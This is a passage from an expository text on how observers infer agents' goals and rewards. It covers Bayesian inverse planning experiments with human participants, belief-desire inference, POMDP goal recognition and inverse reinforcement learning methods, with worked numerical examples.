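This calculation is circular, because the probabilities of the agent's actions depend on the expected cost of a journey, which in turn depends on how often the agent will take a wrong step. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, a forerunner of the 2009 paper, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) use value iteration, which starts from a guess and recalculates the costs and the probabilities in turn until they settle. The value of an action therefore allows for the agent's future mistakes, which the corridor example left out.

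Multiplying step by step also changes the result for the agent in the open grid whose first three steps are to the right. If the agent never errs and picks at random between equally good steps, the likelihood of those three steps is ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth, for the goal three cells to the right and three up, and 1 for the goal straight ahead. That favours the second goal by 8 to 1, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula gave less than 2 to 1.

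The observer can also predict what the agent will do next, by averaging over the goals it might have:

P(next action | past actions) = sum over goals of P(next action | goal) × P(goal | past actions)

After the walker took the left door in the corridor, the observer gave a probability of 0.64 that she was heading for the kitchen. Suppose she now comes to a junction with the kitchen on the left and the library on the right, and she turns toward her goal with probability 0.88. The probability that she turns left is 0.64 × 0.88 + 0.36 × 0.12, or about 0.6. If the observer had assumed she was going to the kitchen, the probability would be 0.88.

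### Four readings of one detour

The three explanations of the woman's about-turn correspond to three different priors over goals. Suppose her street has a station at the east end and a bakery at the west end, and she starts halfway between them. She takes four steps east and then two steps west. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps to her journey, because she has to retrace it, so with β = 1 she steps towards her goal with probability 0.88 and away from it with probability 0.12. At the start, the observer thinks the two destinations are equally probable.

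Under the simplest prior, she has one fixed goal, so the observer must treat any deviation as an error. Four steps are evidence for the station and two for the bakery, which makes the probability that her goal is the station 98%. On this reading, she is still going to the station and has taken two wrong steps.

The second prior lets the goal change. In the 2007 version, the agent keeps its goal after each step with probability 1 − γ (gamma), and otherwise switches to another at random. If γ is 0.1, the observer is undecided after her first step west, with the station at 51%, but gives the bakery 88% after her second. The influence of older steps gradually fades, and it fades faster when γ is higher.

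Under the third prior, she may have a subgoal, a place she has to pass through on the way. Suppose there is a letterbox where she turned round, and one walker in ten has a letter to post. If she was posting a letter and then going to the bakery, all six of her steps were in the right direction. This explanation has a probability of 84%. In Baker and colleagues' model, every square of the maze is a possible subgoal, and none is marked in advance as the letterbox is here.

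Baker and colleagues compare all three models with a rule of thumb that an agent's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. Her last step was to the west, so the rule gives the bakery a probability of 88%, regardless of the first five steps. They obtain this rule from the changing-goal model by letting the goal change arbitrarily after every step. The rule therefore still uses the planner to work out which goal a step leads towards, and it differs from the other models only in ignoring earlier steps. The comparison shows whether people take the whole path into account, but it can't show whether they need a model of planning.

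All but the fixed-goal observer now expect her to go to the bakery, but their predictions would differ if she set out tomorrow on the same business from a house next to the bakery. The observer with the subgoal prior would expect her to walk all the way to the letterbox first, while an observer who thinks she changed her mind would have no reason to expect that.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations set in a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. A was in the upper right corner, B was in the lower right, and C's position varied between conditions. A wall rose from the bottom edge, and in some conditions it had a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Combining different goals, walls and paths gave 36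 conditions and 99 distinct animations.

In the second experiment, also with 16 people, participants saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged which goal the alien had "in mind" at an earlier point marked on it. The experiment used 95 of these animations.

The third experiment tested how 23 people predicted an alien's future actions. Participants watched the same alien make up to four journeys through a maze with one visible goal, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. One route was direct and the other passed through a possible subgoal.

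The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the participants' average judgments, where 1 is a perfect match. Baker and colleagues used cross-validation so that a model couldn't score higher just by having more adjustable parameters.

| Model | Experiment 1: goal at the end of the path so far | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier point | Experiment 3: future route |
|---|---|---|---|
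| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model fits best in the first experiment, but the rule of thumb's correlation is only 0.01 lower. All four models make much the same predictions for most of the animations, so a high correlation is weak evidence for any one of them. The animations with a gap in the wall are more informative.

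### The route not taken

When the wall is solid, the alien has to go over the top to reach either A or B, so participants rated the two goals about equally until the alien was past the wall. A gap in the wall offers a short cut to B. When the alien ignored the gap and went over the top, participants rated B much lower by the seventh step, even though the alien had moved exactly as it would have with a solid wall. Baker and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual inference that the alien would have gone through the gap if it had been heading for B.

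Goldman and colleagues' observer also learned from something that didn't happen, when the space-station operator failed to start the oxygen generator. But that observer needed a plan library to know what the operator could have done. Here the planner finds the unused route from the map. If the observer adds a hole to the wall and solves the maze again, the step over the top becomes a detour for B, so its probability under B falls.

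The models' predictions also differ on these animations. By the tenth step the alien is past the wall, and its latest movements fit A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the alien's earlier path. The three models with a memory reproduced this, but the last-movement rule rated the two goals nearly equal. If the next step led clearly towards B, participants switched to B at once. The last-movement rule also switched, the subgoal model shifted only weakly towards B, and the fixed-goal model still favoured A. Only the changing-goal model matched the participants at both steps. Conditions like these account for all of the last-movement rule's large errors and most of those made by the subgoal and fixed-goal models.

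In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because they assume a single final goal for the whole path. Their output therefore has to be the same at every point along it, while the participants' answers varied.

In the third experiment, the changing-goal model was at a disadvantage because it treats a detour as an arbitrary change of mind. It therefore predicts more arbitrary changes next time, not a return to the same place. Participants, however, became more confident that the alien had a subgoal as the detour got longer and as the alien passed through the same place more often from different starting points.

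Both effects follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose the letterbox is one step east of the woman's starting point, and she takes that step and then walks west to the bakery. This walk is about 7 times as probable if she had a letter to post, because the step east is then not a mistake. But the prior probability of a plain trip to the bakery is 9 times that of a trip with a letter, so the observer still slightly favors the mistake. This low prior on subgoals stops the observer from inferring an errand from every stray step. If the letterbox is two steps away, the factor is 55 instead of 7, and the observer favors the errand by about 6 to 1. The result is the same if she makes the one-step detour on two separate days.

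Baker and colleagues need one model to explain people's judgments in the first two experiments and another for the third, which could seem arbitrary. To address this, they calculated how probable the aliens' paths in each experiment were under each model, without using the participants' judgments. The changing-goal model made the paths in the first two experiments most probable, and the subgoal model did so for the third, matching the results for human judgments. People may therefore have inferred from the paths which kind of goal the aliens had. This makes the switch between models less arbitrary, though the experimenters had designed the paths in the third experiment around subgoals.

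### A theory of the observer

The experimenters drew each path by choosing a goal for the alien and then a route. For some paths they chose B as the goal and sent the alien over the wall even though there was a gap. At the seventh step of such a path, the participants thought B was unlikely, and the changing-goal model also gave it a low probability. The model therefore failed to recognise the alien's goal, but it succeeded as a theory of how people infer goals because it made the same mistake as the participants.

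Baker and colleagues want to know how people interpret actions, so they compare their models with people's judgments. A model that always found the true goal could fit those judgments very badly. This is the main difference from the tests in the previous section, in which Ramírez and Geffner hid a goal from their program and counted how often the program identified it.

The parameter β also has a different meaning here. It reflects how much error the participants expected from the aliens, rather than how reliably the aliens moved. Both experiments used the same paths, but the best-fitting β for the changing-goal model was 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have contributed to this difference, because in the second experiment they told participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. Someone building a recogniser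 would instead fit β to the agent's own behaviour.

A good fit also does not show how people arrive at their judgments. They might have a theory of how agents behave, or they might imagine themselves in the maze and use their own ability to plan. Baker and colleagues accept that their models are compatible with both. The fit does not show that people's judgments about one another are correct, either. The later discussion of agents that plan badly covers that question.

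### When the agent may be mistaken

All these models assume that the agent sees the whole maze and so is never wrong about where anything is. Without this assumption, one action can have two quite different explanations.

Suppose a coffee machine stood in room K until yesterday, when somebody moved it to room C. Room K still has a kettle and tea. A woman takes the door that leads to K. She may want tea, or she may want coffee and not know about the move. Say 70% of people in the building want coffee, 30% want tea, and 40% of each group haven't heard about the move. As before, she takes the door that seems better to her with probability 0.88.

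When she reaches K, she looks in, turns round and leaves. Somebody who wants coffee can now see that there is none and leaves with probability 0.88, compared with 0.12 for somebody who wants tea. The table shows the probability of each explanation as she goes along.

| Explanation | Before she moves | After she takes the door to K | After she looks into K and leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants coffee and knows it is in C | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
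| She wants coffee and thinks it is in K | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| She wants tea | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

After she takes the door, a false belief and a different desire explain her action about equally well. An observer who assumed that everybody was well informed would have put the probability that she wants tea at 0.76. When she turns back, the false belief becomes a much better explanation, because it accounts for both why she went to K and why she left.

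The observer has to infer the belief and the desire together, because what it learns about one depends on the other. If it knew that she never drinks tea, her choice of door would be strong evidence that she hadn't heard about the move. If it knew that she had heard, the same choice would suggest that she wanted tea.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum presented a framework for this kind of joint inference in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compared such a model in detail with human judgments. Their example is a hungry student on a campus with three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and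 goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. Because the Mexican truck isn't there, an observer who considered only the objects in the scene could not infer that it was his goal.

The model represents the student with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is an MDP in which the agent doesn't know for certain what state it is in and assigns a probability to each possibility. To calculate how probable the student's actions are, the observer combines three things:

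- What he can see from where he stands, which is everything in his line of sight.
- How his beliefs change when he sees it, which is by Bayes' rule.
- What he does next, given his new beliefs and his liking for each truck. Each step has a small cost, and he chooses by the softmax rule.

The observer starts with a prior over his desires and initial beliefs, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination.

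In the first experiment, 16 participants watched scenarios of this kind. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much the student liked each truck and what he initially believed was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of the full model and three alternatives. One alternative assumes that the agent knows where everything is, and another assumes that walking takes no effort. The third has no model of the mind and predicts the ratings from cues such as how far the agent moved towards each truck.

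The second experiment reversed the problem. Its 176 participants, recruited online, knew the agent's tastes but couldn't see the food carts, and had to work out where each one was. The agent preferred the Afghan cart to the Burmese one and the Burmese to the Colombian. The carts stood to the north, west and east, and the north and west ones might be closed. In one scenario, the agent sees the north cart, goes to look at the west one, and returns to the north. Most participants worked out that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan one was in the west, closed. The agent would have gone on to the east to look for the Afghan cart if the west one had been Colombian.

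The table gives the correlations with the average ratings, again cross-validated.

| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Locations of the carts (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that leaves out either false beliefs or the effort of walking can barely predict what people think the student believed. Effort matters because, if walking took none, a trip round the building would be weak evidence that he expected to find anything good there. Either omission also worsens the model's predictions about desires, as one would expect if people infer beliefs and desires together.

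The motion-cue model doesn't use a planner, so it provides the test that the 2009 experiments lacked. It did as well as the full model on beliefs, though most of its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each. It also used 10 fitted weights for the first experiment and a new set of 48 for the second. The full model has only one parameter to fit, β, and Baker and colleagues hadn't designed that model for the second task.

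The correlation of 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back". People's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type, and the model's finer predictions there barely correlated with them (0.07). The model's predictions therefore distinguish the seven types, but its predictions about small differences in layout are of some use only for beliefs, where the within-type correlation was 0.28. The experimenters also excluded 5 of their 78 scenarios from the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved that way, so the results don't show how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense.

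The model also doesn't represent finding something out as a goal. People might well say the student went round the building to see which truck was there, but in the model he goes only because the trip may lead to a better lunch. This is often enough to predict his actions. The model can even predict that he would walk to a window and look through it if that were quicker.

### Recovering the goal of a partly informed agent

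Ramírez and Geffner used the same kind of model in their 2011 paper, *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, but to find the agent's actual goal. In their example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. Item B is in drawers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. When he searches a drawer that contains an item, he overlooks it one time in five.

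The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. This raises the probability that he wants only A from 0.4 to 0.53, and lowers the probability that he wants only B from 0.4 to 0.31. A man looking for B would be unlikely to start with drawer 1. If he wants A and didn't find it in either drawer, he has good reason to look in drawer 1 again.

The observing program has no record of what the man saw in the drawers and may have missed some of his actions, so it can't simply multiply the probabilities of his steps. Instead, for each goal, a planner calculates the expected cost of reaching it from the different beliefs the man might have. The program then simulates many searches, choosing each action by the softmax rule. The likelihood of the goal is the share of simulated searches that contain the observed actions in the same order.

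To test the method, Ramírez and Geffner generated searches with a known goal and showed the program 30%, 50% or 70% of the actions. They scored it by whether it ranked the true goal highest, and no human judgments came into it. With 10,000 simulations per goal, the program got these results:

| Domain | Candidate goals | 30% of actions seen | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing an article or getting coffee in an office | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
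| Cooking a dish | 5 | 73% | 85% | 95% |
| Searching the drawers | 3 | 77% | 80% | 93% |

The simulated agents followed the same planner that the program used to interpret them, so the program's model of the agent was close to perfect. The agent and the observer share one POMDP, and only the goal is hidden. The man can be uncertain or unlucky, but the observer is assumed to know what he believed at the start. If he wants B and somebody has wrongly told him that it is in drawer 1, he will start there, and the observer will take this as evidence that he wants A.

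As a remedy, Ramírez and Geffner sketch a method that lists several possible initial beliefs, gives each a prior, and infers the goal and belief together. The coffee example and the 2017 model use essentially the same calculation. It helps only if the man's actual belief is on the list and he and the observer agree about everything else, such as how often people overlook things in drawers. Ramírez and Geffner leave the case where the agent's and observer's models don't match to future work.

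## Inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function

In the food-truck study, the observer had to infer how much the student liked each of three trucks, but it started with the assumptions that the trucks were what he cared about and that each step carried a small penalty. IRL drops most of these assumptions. Any state may have any reward, and the observer looks for rewards that would explain the behaviour.

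*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with an easy version of the task. The observer knows everything about the MDP except its rewards, and also knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every state. The observer assumes that this policy is optimal and has to find the reward functions that would make it so. This reverses the usual "forward" problem of finding the best policy for a given reward function.

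### The condition a reward has to meet

Take three rooms in a row, A, B and C, with doors that always work. On each turn the agent collects the reward of the room it is in, then stays or moves to a neighbouring room. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent's policy is to go to C from wherever it is and stay there. If a, b and c are the unknown rewards of the rooms, the agent can expect the following totals:

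- Starting in C: c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 10c
- Starting in B: b + 9c
- Starting in A: a + 0.9b + 8.1c

The policy is optimal if the agent couldn't do better by changing its action in any room. The agent collects the reward of its present room whatever it does next, so only the totals for the next room matter. In C, staying must be at least as good as moving to B, so 10c ≥ b + 9c, or c ≥ b. In A, moving to B must be at least as good as staying, so b + 9c ≥ a + 0.9b + 8.1c, or a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c. The comparisons in B add no further constraints. For example, if the reward is 0 in B and 1 in C, the reward in A can be anything up to 0.9.

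The same reasoning works for any finite MDP. Write R for the list of rewards, P\* for the table of transition probabilities under the agent's policy, and Pₐ for the table if the agent took some other action a instead. The totals V satisfy V = R + γP\*V, where γ is the discount factor, so V = (I − γP\*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when P\*V is at least as large as PₐV in every state, which gives Ng and Russell's condition:

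(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

The condition is linear in the rewards, so a computer can search the solutions efficiently. It rules out some reward functions, but a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because setting R to zero turns the condition into 0 ≥ 0, whatever the policy. Giving every state the same reward also satisfies it, since no action is then better than another. A later section discusses how much else the condition leaves open.

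### A large margin and small rewards

Ng and Russell choose among the solutions by two preferences. They want the agent's action to be much better than the next-best one, and they want the rewards to be small and mostly zero. Their program therefore maximises

sum over states of (value of the agent's action − value of the next-best action) − λ × sum over states of |R(s)|

while keeping to the condition above. It also needs an upper limit on the size of any reward, because doubling all the rewards would double the margins. The observer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much the second preference counts.

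In the three rooms, the margins add up to 2.9c − 1.9b − a. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, the answer depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 1.9 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.9 and 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that dislikes A and B behaves the same way here as an agent that merely likes C. The choice of λ determines which of the two the observer infers, and the observer can't learn the right λ from the agent's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) proves that there is always a value of λ above which the recovered reward is zero everywhere. It suggests setting λ just below that value, which gives the simplest reward function that still explains something.

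They also tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid in which one move in ten goes in a random direction. Given the optimal action in all 256 squares, the program took 1.65 seconds to find a reward function. The recovered function's cosine similarity to the true one was 0.85, where 1 means the same pattern and a random guess would score about 0. The best policy for the recovered rewards agreed with the true policy in 94% of the squares. The program didn't have to solve the forward problem because its input included the agent's policy.

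*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) avoids the zero solution by also using trajectories known to be worse than the expert's. The observer looks for the reward function that maximizes the gap between the expert's return and theirs, and a reward of zero would make that gap zero.

An observer rarely knows what an agent would do in every state, though, and usually has only a number of demonstrations. Ng and Russell have an algorithm for this case too, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes. The algorithm keeps a list of alternative policies and searches for a reward function under which the demonstrator does better than all of them. It then solves the forward problem for that reward function, adds the resulting policy to the list and repeats.

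### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this loop into a method and proved that it stops. Their main example is driving. A good driver keeps a safe distance, avoids the kerb and pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng can both drive, but doubt that they could write down how much each of these should count.

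They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "is in the right lane" or "has just hit another car":

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … = w · φ(s)

The features φ (phi) are given, and the weights w are unknown. This makes it much easier to compare two policies. Add up each feature over a trajectory, discounting later steps as usual, and average over many trajectories. The result, μ (mu), is a list of feature counts, and the expected total reward of a policy is simply w · μ. Two policies with the same feature counts therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. The learner can look for a policy that matches the expert's counts without ever finding out the true weights:

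1. Calculate the expert's feature counts from the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy and calculate its feature counts.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, keeping the overall size of the weights within a limit.
4. If this margin is small enough, stop.
5. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for these weights, calculate the feature counts of the new policy, and go back to step 3.

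A simpler version replaces step 3 with a projection. In the first round, it sets the weights to the expert's counts minus those of the starting policy. Suppose each of the three rooms has its own feature, and the expert starts in A. The expert's discounted counts are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 8.1 for C. If the starting policy is to stay in A, its counts are 10, 0 and 0. The first weights are then −9, 0.9 and 8.1. The best policy for these weights is to go to C and stay there. This policy matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops.

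The learner now behaves perfectly, but the weights give B a higher reward than A. This difference reflects only how much time the expert and the starting policy spent in each room. The expert would behave the same way if A were worth somewhat more than B. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the true reward function, and that their guarantee covers only the performance of the learned policy.

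"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) tests its algorithm on a simulated motorway. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each. It returns the policy from every round, so the researchers picked one for each style by inspection. The learned driving resembled the demonstration in every case.

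Two of the styles show how the weights can separate an aim from a side effect. In the first, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting every one in that lane. In the second, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back onto it to hit cars. The collision feature averaged 0.06 in both demonstrations. But in the first, the weight was 0.81 for the middle lane and only 0.01 for collisions, while in the second, it was 0.11 for collisions, the highest of any feature listed. These weights match the explanation most people would give, that only the second driver was aiming to hit cars, although the theory doesn't guarantee that the weights will make sense.

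### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a typical problem contains too little information for a single answer. Their observer starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it with each action it sees. The likelihood is the softmax rule again:

P(action a in state s | R) ∝ exp(α × Q\*(s, a, R))

α (alpha) has the same role as β in earlier sections. Q\* is the total reward the agent would get if it took action a now and acted optimally afterwards. As in inverse planning, the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihoods of all the observed actions.

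This deals with the zero solution without a special rule. Suppose the observer of the three rooms considers only four reward functions, equally probable at first. Three of them assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other two, and the fourth assigns 0 to all three. α is 1, and the observer watches the agent go from A to B, then to C, and then stay there for a turn.

| Reward function | At first | After A to B | After B to C | After staying in C |
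|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has a reward | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Only B has a reward | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Only C has a reward | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| No room has a reward | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

An agent with no rewards would choose at random, so it would be just as likely to take other walks as this one. If the agent stays in C for ten more turns, the probability of the zero reward function falls below 1%, but that function still satisfies Ng and Russell's condition however long the agent stays.

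If the observer needs a single reward function, it can average the possible ones, weighted by their probability. After the first turn in C, the average reward is 0.02 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.69 for C. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, to act well under this uncertainty, a learner should follow the best policy for the average reward function.

With more states, the observer can't list all the candidates, so it samples them. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and finds its best policy. It then repeatedly makes a small change to the rewards and moves to the new reward function with a probability that depends on how well the new one explains the actions compared with the old one. Calculating Q\* takes the most computation because it requires the best policy. But a small change to the rewards usually leaves the best policy as it was, which the program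 can check quickly. When the policy does change, a few improvements to the old one are normally enough to find the new one.

The prior allows the observer to use what it knows about the task. If most states probably have little or no reward, it can use a prior that peaks at zero. If the agent is probably heading for a goal, it can use one that favors a few high rewards and many low ones. Ramachandran and Amir also show that, when the observer knows the whole policy and the policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's method amounts to picking the single most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero. The method's penalty on the size of the rewards corresponds to this prior.

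In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's. The agents weren't quite optimal, because one had stopped learning a little early and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Ng and Russell's method has no parameter for suboptimal behaviour, so the tests favoured the newer method.

### Weighting whole paths

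Feature matching has an ambiguity of its own. Many different mixtures of policies can have the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng don't say which to prefer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the expert's counts and is otherwise as undecided as possible, in the sense of having the highest entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has a simple form:

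P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible paths, so the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal total rewards are equally probable, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward.

Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model resembles the softmax rule but applies to whole paths instead of single actions. They show the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and then divide, while route 3 leaves by its own road. If the traveller chooses between actions, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model, she takes each road out of A half the time, so route 3 has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. These probabilities may differ on the way back, because the routes divide in other places. If she chooses between whole paths, each route has a probability of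 one third in both directions.

The same difference appears on the open grid when the goal is three cells to the right and three up. The agent's three steps to the right had a probability of one eighth when it chose step by step. Weighting whole paths instead gives them a probability of one twentieth, if longer routes are rare enough to ignore.

To find the rewards, the program adjusts the weights on the features until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. The direction of each adjustment is simply

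observed feature counts − feature counts expected under the current weights

Suppose taxi drivers cover 6 miles of motorway on an average trip, and the current weights predict 4. The program then makes motorways a little more attractive and tries again. Listing every path to get the expected counts would take far too long, so the program calculates them in two passes:

1. It works backwards from the end of the journey. For each state, it adds up the exponential weights of all the paths that lead on from there.
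2. It divides the weight that goes through each action by the total for the state, which gives the probability of the action.
3. It works forwards from the starting point, using these probabilities to calculate how often the agent should visit each state.
4. It multiplies the visits by the features of each state and adds up the results.

The backward pass solves a version of the forward problem, so the program has to repeat it each time it adjusts the reward function. But when outcomes are certain, the objective has only one maximum, so the program can't get stuck at a lower one.

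When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies each path's weight by the probability of the chance outcomes it requires. This overstates the agent's willingness to gamble. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another always leads to 5. The weight of the first door is about ½ × exp(10), which is 74 times the weight of the second, exp(5). The model therefore predicts that the agent will take the gamble, even though its average reward is 0. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, averages over the outcomes that the agent can't control before applying the exponential, so it predicts that the agent will take the 5. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

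Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest, given where each began and ended. The table shows how much of the distance each model's predicted route shared with the real one, and how often the two routes matched for at least 90% of the distance.

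| Model | Distance shared | Routes at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Largest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences at all, and only about a quarter came from weighting whole paths.

### Rewards from neural networks

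Everything so far requires somebody to list the states or choose the features. Adversarial IRL replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that computes a reward directly from the state. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes Abbeel and Ng's loop as a contest in which one program learns to tell the expert from the imitators so far and another looks for a policy that will pass as the expert. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) runs such a contest between networks. One network, the discriminator, sees a step from state s to state s′ by action a and estimates the probability that the expert took it:

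D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the imitator would take that action. The two networks train in turn, the discriminator to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the imitator to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. After training, g is the reward function. The other term, h, accounts for the benefit of moving to a better position, so that g doesn't have to reward steps that merely lead towards something good. Under certain conditions, which include deterministic outcomes and a true reward that depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant. The imitator improves a little in each round, so the program doesn't fully solve the forward problem until the end, but it needs an environment or simulator in which to train the imitator.

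### Learning without the loop

The table compares the methods by what they need and how often they solve the forward problem.

| Method | Data | Result | Solutions of the forward problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin, known policy | The agent's action in every state | One reward function | None |
| Feature matching | Demonstrations; features | A series of policies, each with its weights | One per round |
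| Bayesian IRL | Any number of observed actions; a prior; α | A distribution over reward functions | One at the start, then a partial one whenever the best policy changes |
| Maximum entropy | Demonstrations; features | One set of weights and a probability for every path | One per adjustment of the weights |
| Adversarial IRL | Demonstrations; an environment to practise in | A reward network and a policy | Many partial ones |

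The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes most IRL algorithms as a loop that alternately updates the reward and the policy. Much of the recent work is aimed at removing this loop.

One way is to use the softmax rule in reverse. In the earlier example, a walker who wanted the kitchen took the left door with probability 0.88 and the right door with probability 0.12, because the left route was two steps shorter. An observer who has seen her make this choice many times can work backwards. The logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is 2, so the left door must be worth 2 more to her. The observer needs only a good estimate of how often she takes each action, which is an ordinary classification task and doesn't require a planner. To turn the values of actions into rewards, the observer then subtracts the value of what comes afterwards, which can be estimated by regression. *Inverse Reinforcement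 Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes this approach.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also recovers the values first, but with a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The method trains the reward and the policy once each, using only recorded demonstrations. In the paper's tests, it recovered rewards at least as well as the leading methods and took much less time to train.

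Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that maximum-entropy IRL is the same probabilistic model as dynamic discrete choice, an older model that economists use to study decisions over time. John Rust's 1987 method solves the forward problem for each guess at the rewards. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller's 1993 method, published seven years before Ng and Russell's paper, avoids this repeated work by starting from the observed frequency of each choice. Rust's method becomes too slow when there are many states, and Hotz and Miller's needs a good estimate of the transition probabilities.

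*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with the whole set of feasible reward functions instead of choosing one, and doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal. It measures a demonstrator's shortfall as the most reward any policy could collect minus the reward the demonstrator collects.

### Many journeys or one

The taxi study shows how inverse reinforcement learning differs from goal recognition. Each trip had its own destination, which was known because the records were complete. The program treated the destination as a place where the costs stop, and used thousands of trips to estimate the preferences the drivers shared, such as how much they disliked sharp turns. A goal recogniser, by contrast, is given the cost of every action and part of one journey, and must infer where the journey will end.

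The recogniser returns a goal, or a probability for each goal on a list, whereas IRL returns a reward for every state, including those the agent never visited. The rewards for unvisited states come from the observer's other assumptions. Ng and Russell's penalty tends to set them to zero, a Bayesian observer relies largely on its prior, and a method with features gives a new road the same reward as similar roads.

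An observer can use the two together. In Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the learned preferences also serve to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a route. If the driver has gone from A to B, the formula in their maximum-entropy paper is

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

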